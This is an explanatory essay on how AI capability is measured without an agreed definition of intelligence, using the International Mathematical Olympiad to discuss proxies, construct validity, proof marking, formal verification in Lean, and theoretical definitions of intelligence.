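# Measuring AI Capability Without a Definition of Intelligence: The International Mathematical Olympiad as a Test Case

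## The measurement problem and the mathematics contest used as an example

Measuring AI capability means setting AI systems tasks and using their scores to judge what they can do. Companies use these scores to choose between models, laboratories to find out whether this year's model improves on last year's, and forecasters and governments to track how fast the technology is moving. Most of them would like to compare something close to intelligence, but they have no agreed definition of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers argue over whether language models are intelligent but cannot measure intelligence directly, so they have to build substitutes.

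The problem extends well beyond the word "intelligence". Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In practice, people test anyway by picking a task with a clear score and using that score to represent what they cannot define.

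The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students, has become one of the best-known tasks of this kind. AI systems went from a silver-medal score in 2024 to reported perfect scores in 2026.

### The basic terms

Suppose a teacher wants to know how well her pupils understand the French Revolution. Their understanding is a *construct*, an attribute that she cannot observe but hopes to measure with a test. So she *operationalises* it, which means she replaces the vague concept with a stated procedure whose outcome anyone can observe, in this case a one-hour test with ten questions and a marking guide.

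The resulting mark is a *proxy*, an observable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. For example, a tourist who picks a restaurant by the length of the queue outside is using the queue as a proxy for the quality of the food.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A national exam allows pupils to be compared in the same way, since they all answer the same questions and are marked using the same guide. Each task or question is called an *item*. In GSM8K, a benchmark Bean and colleagues use as an example, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are primary-school arithmetic word problems, and the scoring rule is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

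*Capability* means what a system can do under stated conditions, which may differ from what it usually does. A driver who parks perfectly in a tight space during her driving test has that capability, even if she avoids tight spaces afterwards. A claim about capability includes the conditions, because a pupil who can do long division with a calculator may not be able to do it without one.

*Validity* concerns whether a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. If the history examination allows so little time that only fast writers finish, the marks partly measure handwriting speed, and a high mark is weaker evidence of knowing history. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts performance outside the test. A driving test has predictive validity to the extent that people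 who do well on it have fewer accidents afterwards.

For the IMO, the usual construct is mathematical reasoning, the items are six problems, and the proxy is a total out of 42.

### How the olympiad works

Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, with seven countries taking part. Shanghai hosted the 67th in July 2026, and MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) reports 117 teams and 666 contestants, both records.

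Under the IMO's *Regulations*, a country may send up to six contestants, who compete as individuals. They must be school students under 20 (for 2026, born on or after 1 July 2006). On each of two consecutive days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, with pens, rulers and compasses but no calculators, books or computers. Participating countries propose the problems, which should be new, and the Jury, made up of the team leaders, chooses six from a confidential shortlist. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics (counting and arranging), geometry and number theory. They need no university mathematics, but they are extremely hard. According to the IMO, only a few of the 600 or more contestants solve all six in a typical year, and sometimes nobody does.

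Contestants write full proofs in their own language, and each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Team leaders and a separate group of markers, the coordinators, read the scripts independently against a marking scheme that the Jury approved before the contest, then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to a senior marker for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, the olympiad coach Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance (2025) and was a coordinator in both years, says these meetings are much friendlier in practice than the joke about an "organized fight" suggests, in which leaders act as the defence and coordinators as the prosecution.

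No fixed score earns a medal. The rules call for gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, and for medals to go to no more than half the contestants unless two-thirds of the Jury approve a larger number. The Jury therefore sets the cut-offs after the marking, from that year's distribution of scores. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reports that since 2015 Jury members have voted on charts of how many medals each option would give, without being told which scores the options correspond to, to make it harder for leaders to vote for the cut-offs that suit their own teams.

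The cut-offs move a good deal from one year to the next. These are the figures for the last two contests, with the cut-offs from British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) and British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) and the medal counts from Myers:

| Year | Gold from | Silver from | Bronze from | Gold, silver and bronze medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 72, 104, 145 |
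| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 | 55, 105, 189 |

A New Zealand contestant scored 29 in 2025 and took silver, according to New Zealand Maths Olympiad's *2025 IMO Results*. A British contestant scored 29 in 2026, with four complete solutions and one point on another problem, and took gold. Ties also make the number of gold medals sensitive to the cut-off. Chen counts 45 contestants on exactly 35 points in 2025, so a gold cut-off one point higher would have left 27 gold medals instead of 72. The score an AI system needs to reach "gold-medal level" therefore depends on how several hundred teenagers performed that year.

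### What a proof earns that an answer does not

Some IMO problems ask for a proof of a given statement. Others ask contestants to determine something, and these have a short answer that a marker could check in a second, but the answer by itself earns very little credit.

Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO shows why. In this problem, a line is *sunny* if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a whole number n of at least 3, n different lines must together cover every point (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer, which *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) gives in one line, is 0, 1 or 3 for every n.

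A contestant could guess the answer by drawing the cases n = 3, 4 and 5, but a proof has to cover every n and rule out having exactly 2 sunny lines or more than 3. One proof goes like this.

The marked points form a triangle with n points along each side, which makes 3n − 3 points on its outline. A line that does not run along a side meets the outline in at most two places, so n such lines cover at most 2n outline points, which is too few when n is 4 or more. One of the lines must therefore run along a side. Lines along the sides are not sunny, so removing that line and its points leaves the same puzzle with n − 1 in place of n and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this until n is 3 leaves six points and three lines.

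If one of the three lines runs along a side, the other two must cover a small triangle of three points. One of them has to pass through two of these points, which makes it not sunny, and the other may or may not be sunny, so the number of sunny lines is 0 or 1. If none of the three runs along a side, each must cover exactly two points. No such line can pass through two corners, so each joins a corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. All three lines are then sunny. To finish, the contestant draws an arrangement for each of 0, 1 and 3 sunny lines when n is 3, and adds a line along a side each time n grows by one.

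A contestant who guesses the right answer writes down the same answer as one who proves it, but scores far less. A correct answer with no proof earns at most 1 of the 7 points, according to a preview of the 2025 contest by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. This figure comes from an informed observer rather than a published rule, since as far as Chen knows, the IMO's marking schemes are not public. It fits the traditional scale that Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024), gives in *Against exploitable rubrics*: 7 for a solved problem, 6 for a solution with a tiny slip, 5 for one with a small gap away from the main idea, 2 for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for some significant progress, and 0 for special cases and busy work.

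The gap between 2 and 5 is deliberate. Under a traditional marking scheme, a contestant who proves either half of a two-part problem might get 2 points, and one who proves both gets 7. Chen complains that recent schemes increasingly just add up points for the pieces, which rewards partial solutions more generously. Even so, most of the scripts he read for Problem 5 in 2024 scored 0, 1 or 7. An IMO total is still roughly seven times the number of problems solved.

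### Two ways for a machine to produce a proof

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a problem, it produces a word or part of a word, adds that to the text so far, and repeats this thousands of times. Developers then train the model further by rewarding good outputs. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that in mathematics this further training relied heavily on problems with short answers, which a computer can mark. Recent models typically generate a long stretch of working first, in which they try approaches and drop them, and then write a clean solution in ordinary language and formulas, much like a contestant's script. Someone still has to check that solution for errors, because the process doesn't guarantee that each line follows from the one before, and a false step can read as smoothly as a true one.

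A formal system writes its proof in a language that a computer can check. This is usually Lean, which the Microsoft researcher Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, according to Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*. Someone translates the problem into Lean as a theorem with a blank where the proof should be. The AI system then proposes a step, such as applying a known result from Lean's library of mathematics. Lean either returns an error or accepts the step and lists what remains to prove. The system can try a huge number of steps and back out of dead ends. When nothing remains to prove, Lean has checked the whole proof down to its axioms. The part that proposes the steps may be a language model, so formal and informal systems differ in who or what checks the proof.

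Checking by program still leaves work for people. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers, who chaired the committee that drew up the 2024 shortlist, warns of a high risk of mistakes in the translated problem. Lean's conventions differ from a contestant's in small ways. For example, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. A careless translation can make a hard problem easy or a true statement false, and Lean checks the proof only against the translated statement.

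Problems that ask for an answer have another loophole. Myers gives the example of finding all exponents n for which some positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The real answer is 1 and 2, and proving it means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a system could give the answer as "the set of all n for which such numbers exist" and then prove, in one step, that this set equals itself. Lean would accept that proof, so a human has to check the answer and reject it.

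### Why the difference matters for scoring

Markers can score a proof in ordinary language directly on the 0-to-7 scale, but the score depends on their judgement, and good markers differ. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest with the same scale. The annotators gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. These figures probably overstate the disagreement on a typical script, because the researchers had planted subtle errors in correct solutions to make them lose particular points, and markers have most room to differ over partial credit. Even so, the results are a reason not to read much into a difference of a point or two, especially when a medal cut-off falls between the two scores.

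A formal proof removes that argument. Once people have checked the translation and the answer, the proof passes or fails, and two testers running the same file should get the same result. But formal checking has no natural equivalent of a 6 out of 7. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, call it overly punitive for reasoning that is mostly correct, since a minor error can make a proof fail when a human marker would have taken off one point. This seems a modest loss on a contest where most scripts earn nearly everything or nearly nothing. Still, a formal system's 28 and a language model's 28 can come from different kinds of marking.

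Testers can avoid both problems by marking only final answers, which is cheap and exact. Petrov and colleagues object that this gives credit to flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. On the sunny-lines problem, the guesser would get full marks.

Anyone who wants to use the IMO to measure AI capability must first decide how much of a definition of intelligence they need and whether the contest is a sensible proxy for it. They must then set the rules and the marking, and interpret the score against human scores. After that, they have to check for memorised answers and faulty problems, compare the score with results from other tests, ask whether it predicts success in mathematical research, and identify the abilities the contest doesn't test.

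## Deciding how much definition is needed

Someone who wants to know whether this year's AI systems reason better than last year's could define intelligence exactly and derive a test from the definition. They could also declare that the test is the definition, start with a rough test and improve it, or define only as much as their purpose requires. Physicists, psychologists and computer scientists have tried all four, mostly long before language models existed.

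### Defining intelligence first

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the reason for starting with a definition. Without a more precise one, they believe, people trying to build generally intelligent machines will lack reliable ways to measure progress. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already proposed one. They collected experts' definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this into a formula:

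Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
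- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The agent plays every possible game, and its score is a weighted total of its results, with simpler games counting more.

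The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, although the formula fits the four given numbers just as well, because 10 comes from a simpler rule.

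The definition's strengths are that it applies equally to a person, a dog or a program, and that narrow systems do badly on it. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It would do extremely well in one fairly complex environment and poorly nearly everywhere else, so its total would be very low. A system that could only solve olympiad problems would have a low total for the same reason, even if it won many gold medals.

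Nobody can calculate the score, because finding K means finding the shortest program that describes an environment. A tester could start with a program that works and then try all the shorter ones, but some of those will run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling which will eventually finish. So a tester can show that an environment's complexity is at most 500 bits by producing a 500-bit program that describes it, but usually can't show that no shorter one exists.

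Legg and Hutter acknowledge this. They suggest testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments, using a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes the measure computable. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test used such a measure for letter sequences. It rates "a, d, g, j" (the next letter is m) at complexity 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (the next is g) at 12. Legg and Hutter describe the results with human test-takers as intuitively reasonable, and the C-Test as the only formal definition they knew of that had led to a usable test. However, the C-Test covers only letter sequences, which are a small part of all possible environments.

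### The choice of reference machine

K also depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Take a toy case with two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B earns the reverse. Suppose that on one reference machine the maze has a complexity of 2 bits and the card game 5 bits. The weights are then 1/4 and 1/32. A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.231, and B scores 0.2/4 + 0.9/32, or about 0.078. On a machine that swaps the two complexities, the scores swap as well:

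| | Maze 2 bits, card game 5 bits | Maze 5 bits, card game 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.078 | 0.231 |

Neither agent has changed, but the ranking has.

Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K, and they expect it to be short for reasonable machines. A small change in K won't blur the difference between an environment that takes a thousand bits to describe and one that takes a million, but it can change the weights substantially. A difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the toy case.

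Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly the choice of reference machine can distort scores. (Hutter co-wrote the original definition.) In one kind of environment, a particular first move brings the maximum reward forever, and any other first move brings no reward, ever. A suitable choice of reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. An agent that happens to make the right first move then scores close to 1, and every other agent scores close to 0, whatever else it can do. With constructions like this, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. They also prove that an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

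These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory test for which machines are natural. Requiring that programs translate easily to and from some standard machine would still leave someone to choose that machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. This is probably the most important point for a practical tester, because anyone who combines several results into one score has to choose weights, and the formula doesn't remove that choice. The IMO, for example, weights its six problems equally, giving each 7 points regardless of difficulty.

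### Intelligence as efficient learning

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, it makes no difference how much an agent knew at the start. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from one to the other. Roughly, each task contributes:

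value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over all the tasks and over the courses of training the system might go through, weighted by how likely each course is.

*Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that is still missing after combining the simplest program that gets all the practice examples right with whatever the system knew before training. If the practice answers carry over to the real test unchanged, the difficulty is 0 and the task contributes nothing to the score. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already had, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and one needed half as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that system counts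 as twice as intelligent.

This greatly changes the meaning of an olympiad score. A teenager who scores 35 has read at most a few shelves of mathematics books, while a language model with the same score has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. By Chollet's definition, the teenager is far more intelligent. He says explicitly that comparing the highest skill two systems reach does not compare their intelligence.

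To get a number from Chollet's formula, someone has to choose the tasks, the value of each, the skill level that counts as solving it and the training that the systems receive. The hardest part is measuring what the systems knew beforehand. Generalisation difficulty, prior knowledge and experience all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. For comparisons with humans, he wants tests that need only the knowledge people are born with, such as a sense of objects and small numbers. The olympiad doesn't meet this standard because it needs years of learned mathematics.

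Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right, and it does little to weaken a definition meant only to be useful.

A definition of intelligence that nobody can calculate can still help people write better test questions. Chollet built a test called ARC, a set of puzzles in which test-takers work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. He scores it by the share of puzzles solved rather than with his formula, but his definition influenced the design. The developers of AI systems haven't seen the final puzzles, each puzzle comes with only about three examples, and Chollet lists the knowledge that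 he assumes.

### Letting the test be the definition

The opposite approach is to stop looking for anything behind the score. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Einstein had impressed him by showing that it makes no sense to say two distant events happen at the same time until someone specifies how to check. On Bridgman's view, known as *operationalism*, the length of a table is what you get by laying a ruler along it. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already described intelligence in a similar way in 1923, as what the tests test.

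If "mathematical ability" means a total out of 42 under the IMO's rules, anyone can find out whether one system has more of it than another without arguing about intelligence. Testers also have to write down their procedure. Other people can then check a claim that a system scored 35 in nine hours without internet access, which they can't do with a claim that it "thinks like a mathematician".

The standard objection to operationalism is that, taken literally, it implies that two different procedures measure two different things. People measure a table with a ruler, but astronomers measure the distance to the Moon using angles or the travel time of light, so the two lengths would be different concepts with the same name. Bridgman accepted this. He held that each set of operations should strictly have its own name, and that people can use the same name for two sets only because their results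 agree where both apply.

This consequence is awkward for AI testing because most people who run the tests want to compare results across years and marking methods. The 2025 and 2026 olympiads had different problems, so they would define two different abilities, and it would make no sense to say that a system had improved between them. Checking a proof with Lean would also measure something different from having a coordinator mark it.

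Operationalism also implies that a test can't mismeasure the ability it tests. Suppose a system scores 42 because its developers trained it on leaked solutions. Most people would say the score exaggerates its mathematical ability. An operationalist can write a stricter procedure, but can't justify it by saying the old one mismeasured the ability, because operationalism defines the ability by the old procedure. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping Bridgman's insistence on a written procedure and dropping his claim that a concept means nothing more than the procedure used to measure it.

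Alan Turing's proposal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) looks similar, but he wasn't defining thinking. He dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and asked instead whether a machine could do well in an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be too unlike a person to win, which would be impossible if the game defined thinking.

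A replacement question is useful if it is easier to answer than the original and close enough to it to be worth answering. "Can an AI system earn a gold-medal score within the contestants' time limit?" is easier to answer than "Is it intelligent?" But Turing had reason to think his question was close to the original, because a judge can ask about almost anything. His sample conversation includes a sonnet, an addition and a chess problem. The olympiad covers four areas of mathematics at secondary-school level, so a good result there is much weaker evidence about intelligence in general than passing Turing's test would be.

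### Starting rough and correcting the test

People can measure something long before they can define it, as they did with temperature. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they did so in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first judged temperature by touch. In the early seventeenth century, they built thermoscopes, which showed changes in warmth but had no numbers. People trusted thermoscopes at first because their readings mostly matched touch, and later trusted them more than touch. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope will give one reading.

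To put numbers on thermometers, scientists needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. Early suggestions included the melting of butter and the air in deep cellars. Boiling water was better, but its temperature varied with the air pressure, the vessel and even what people counted as boiling. In the 1770s, a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam above the water, where the temperature was steadier.

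A harder problem was that mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree in between. To find out which is right, you need to know whether mercury or alcohol expands evenly as the temperature rises, and for that you already need a thermometer you can trust. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault could therefore reject mercury as a standard without any theory of what temperature is.

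A theoretical definition of temperature came afterwards. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed one in 1848 based on the physics of heat engines, and physicists eventually used a revised version to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

AI testers can likewise start with the rough judgement that some problems take more ability than others, build a test, and drop it if its results are inconsistent. By Regnault's check, two olympiads of similar design should rank the same systems in roughly the same order, and two markers should give the same script roughly the same mark. Testers can check both without defining mathematical reasoning.

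But temperature turned out to be a single quantity, which is why different thermometers came to agree as people improved them, and intelligence may not be one. There is some evidence that human intelligence is, since Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests all measure about the same thing and predict academic performance, but they doubt that this carries over to machines. A computer could combine one program for number sequences, another for patterns of shapes and a third for verbal analogies, earn a respectable IQ score, and be nearly useless at everything else. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues split artificial general intelligence into ten parts in their 2025 definition, although they still add these up into one score.

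Another difference is that AI developers study last year's tests and train their next system to do better on them, whereas publishing last year's readings doesn't change how mercury expands.

Finally, intelligence may never get a theory as temperature did. We can tell that Regnault was on the right track partly because thermodynamics later explained why. Without a theory of intelligence, testers may end up with a set of tests that agree because they share the same bias, and have no way of noticing. The analogy is therefore more convincing for a narrow ability, such as writing olympiad proofs, than for intelligence as a whole. Measuring a narrow ability is still useful, just as thermometers were useful to brewers in the eighteenth century, decades before Thomson's definition of temperature.

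### Defining for a purpose

Most testers have a particular question and can define their terms to fit it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer and a cognitive scientist who both want to measure a model's mathematical ability. The engineer wants to know how accurate the model will be in a particular application, and the scientist wants to compare it with human thinking. They don't need the same definition, and probably shouldn't use the same test.

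Psychologists have argued for decades about how to justify a test when nobody can precisely define the attribute it measures. In the classic answer, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl held that such an attribute, or construct, gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of claims that link it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A tester uses the network to make predictions and then checks them. For example, a system that is good at mathematical reasoning should do well on unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty, and should do equally well on a geometry problem if someone renames the points. If the score collapses when the names change, either the test isn't measuring mathematical reasoning or the claims about mathematical reasoning are wrong.

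This approach lets testers start before they have a finished definition. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a network may be vague and incomplete at first, and that researchers fill it in as they go. But a thin network yields few predictions, so testers can accept a test as valid too easily. The network for AI systems is very thin, because researchers know few general laws that link "reasoning" in a language model to anything else.

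Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. Correlation isn't enough. Among primary-school children, shoe size predicts arithmetic scores quite well because older children have bigger feet and know more arithmetic, but shoe size doesn't measure arithmetic ability.

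By this standard, the IMO is a valid test of mathematical reasoning in AI systems only if the systems have that attribute and having more of it produces higher scores. A score could also rise because the developers allowed more attempts, the system had seen a similar problem, or the marker was generous. Nobody has shown that a language model has a single attribute that corresponds to "mathematical reasoning", so a strict follower of Borsboom and colleagues couldn't yet call the olympiad valid.

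Their account seems to better explain what it means to measure something, while Cronbach and Meehl's is more helpful to someone who has to collect evidence now. How much the disagreement matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants help writing proofs only needs a score that predicts which model will be most helpful, and it could use the equivalent of shoe size if that worked. Someone who announces that AI systems are getting better at reasoning is making a claim about what causes the scores, and needs evidence that it is reasoning.

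### From concept to measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, break the job of defining for a purpose into steps, using a framework from the social sciences. For the olympiad, the steps might look like this:

1. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by "mathematical reasoning", including meanings that conflict.
2. The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition that connects the idea to something observable. A tester might choose "the ability to write complete and correct proofs for new problems that need only secondary-school mathematics", and decide to judge each proof by how complete it is and add up the results.
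3. The *measurement instruments* are the six problems, the time limit, the marking scheme and the markers.
4. The *measurements* are the scores, such as 35 out of 42.

After that, the tester checks whether the scores mean what they are supposed to mean, and may have to revise an earlier step. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for this check, ranging from whether the test looks reasonable at first sight to how its use affects people. They also ask testers to say what larger set their data are meant to represent. One year's six problems, for example, might represent olympiad problems in general, or only the kind that year's Jury liked.

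The main benefit is that people can see what they are arguing about. Suppose a company announces a gold-medal score. One critic says the markers overlooked a gap in Problem 3, and another says contest problems have little to do with real mathematics. A second round of marking could settle the first objection, which is about the instruments, but not the second, which is about the definition. Mathematicians and teachers can join the argument about the definition without knowing anything about machine learning.

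According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often skip the second step and go straight from a broad idea to a set of questions. They give the example of two well-known mathematics benchmarks that start from very different ideas. MATH, a set of competition problems, was introduced as a test of "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath, a much harder set from Epoch AI, was introduced with reference to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A model could be good at problem solving without being any use for research, but people cite both benchmarks as evidence of mathematical reasoning.

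Wallach and colleagues also warn against giving AI systems tests designed for humans without adapting them. The IMO is such a test. The Jury chooses problems to distinguish between several hundred talented teenagers, and the rules are written for contestants who work alone, write by hand and have not memorized every olympiad problem since 1959. Anyone who uses the contest to test AI has to decide which of these conditions are part of the ability being measured.

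All of this takes time, and Wallach and colleagues have heard the objection that existing tests "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough now that people rely on AI systems in so many settings, but they also say that the standard of evidence should depend on the stakes. A one-sentence definition is probably enough for a developer who wants to compare two versions of a model quickly, but a government that plans to regulate systems above a certain score needs a much more thorough one.

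### What benchmark authors do in practice

The review by Bean and colleagues is the best source on how fully benchmarks define what they measure. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove off-topic articles, after comparing its decisions with human ones on 50 articles. The 29 expert reviewers cut the remaining 522 to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

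One reviewer answered a set of questions about each article, including what the benchmark was for, whether the article defined this, how the tasks were chosen and what evidence the article gave. A second reviewer repeated the work for 46 articles as a consistency check. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences in the results don't mean much.

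Most of the articles defined what they set out to measure. The reported share with contested definitions is 47.8%, but the data support only "about half". The appendix counts 225 contested definitions, 203 widely agreed ones and 27 cases with none. These add up to 455 instead of 445, and 225 is slightly more than half of 445.

Fewer articles gave evidence than gave definitions. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, 32.4% included a human score for comparison, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and there is little reason to expect those to be more carefully validated.

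The reviewers judged 435 times that the claims in an article fitted its own definition, and only 18 times that they didn't. So benchmark authors mostly keep their claims within their own definitions. The bigger risk may be that other people repeat the score without the definition, or that there was no clear definition to repeat. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes a similar complaint about implicit definitions and proposes that testers publish every question, answer and mark along with the total. Readers could then at least see what a benchmark rewards.

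Bean and colleagues ask authors for a precise working definition of reasoning, a statement of what it leaves out, and separate scores for separate parts of the ability. They don't ask authors to settle what reasoning is before testing for it. Where people can't agree on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what *doesn't* count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. An olympiad tester could say in a few lines that the test concerns written proofs of new problems, and that it doesn't count correct answers without proofs or proofs the system has seen before.

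## Choosing a task to stand for the capability

A tester who has settled on a working definition, such as the ability to write complete proofs for new problems at secondary-school level, still has to choose a task. A good task has a clear outcome, new items each time, and a group of people to compare with. It is also too hard for present systems, and there is no known way to score well on it without the ability being tested. The IMO met most of these conditions in 2019, when researchers first proposed it as a public challenge for AI, but it meets fewer of them now.

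### How well the olympiad fits

An IMO score is nearly as clear as the result of a chess game, although markers need judgement to reach it. For AI entrants, the bigger problems are who can check the marking and which results are made public. In January 2023, in *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020), a long-running thread on the Lean users' forum, Joseph Myers listed some conditions for keeping entrants honest. He wanted marking criteria that outsiders could apply, which rules out the IMO's unpublished schemes. He also wanted entrants to declare in advance that they were taking part. Otherwise, companies can try the problems privately and announce their results only if they do well. If ten companies each had a 10% chance of a lucky gold, the public would hear of at least one gold about 65% of the time.

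The IMO is a good source of new problems. Luxembourg, Ukraine, Russia, Switzerland, Latvia and Taiwan supplied the six problems for 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad, and a system that finished training before July can't have read the solutions. But there are only six problems a year, so one lucky match between a problem and a system's strengths can add 7 points, a sixth of the maximum.

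Few benchmarks have a better human reference group than the IMO. Several hundred well-prepared contestants attempt the same problems under the same conditions, and Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* puts gold medallists in roughly the top 8% of them. The contestants' marks also show how hard each problem was for people, though different problems may be hard for a machine. In 2026, all six British contestants got full marks on Problems 1 and 4, but only one scored more than a point on Problem 3 or Problem 6.

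The contest was at first almost too hard to be a useful measure, because a test on which every system scores zero can't show which of them is improving. Leonardo de Moura told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that if Lean took part that year, "we'd probably get a zero". A contributor to *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (Rute, 2021), another thread on the Lean forum, would have been extremely impressed by a single point out of 42. As late as July 2023, Myers reported that a coordinator had given ChatGPT that year's Problem 1 and got back nonsense, without even a correct guess at the answer.

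By July 2026 the total out of 42 was no longer a good way to separate leading AI systems, after serving that purpose for only about two years. Companies reported full marks, which only seven of the 666 contestants achieved, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports full marks even for Kimi K3, an openly available model, when it ran inside software that organised its work into solving, reviewing and checking.

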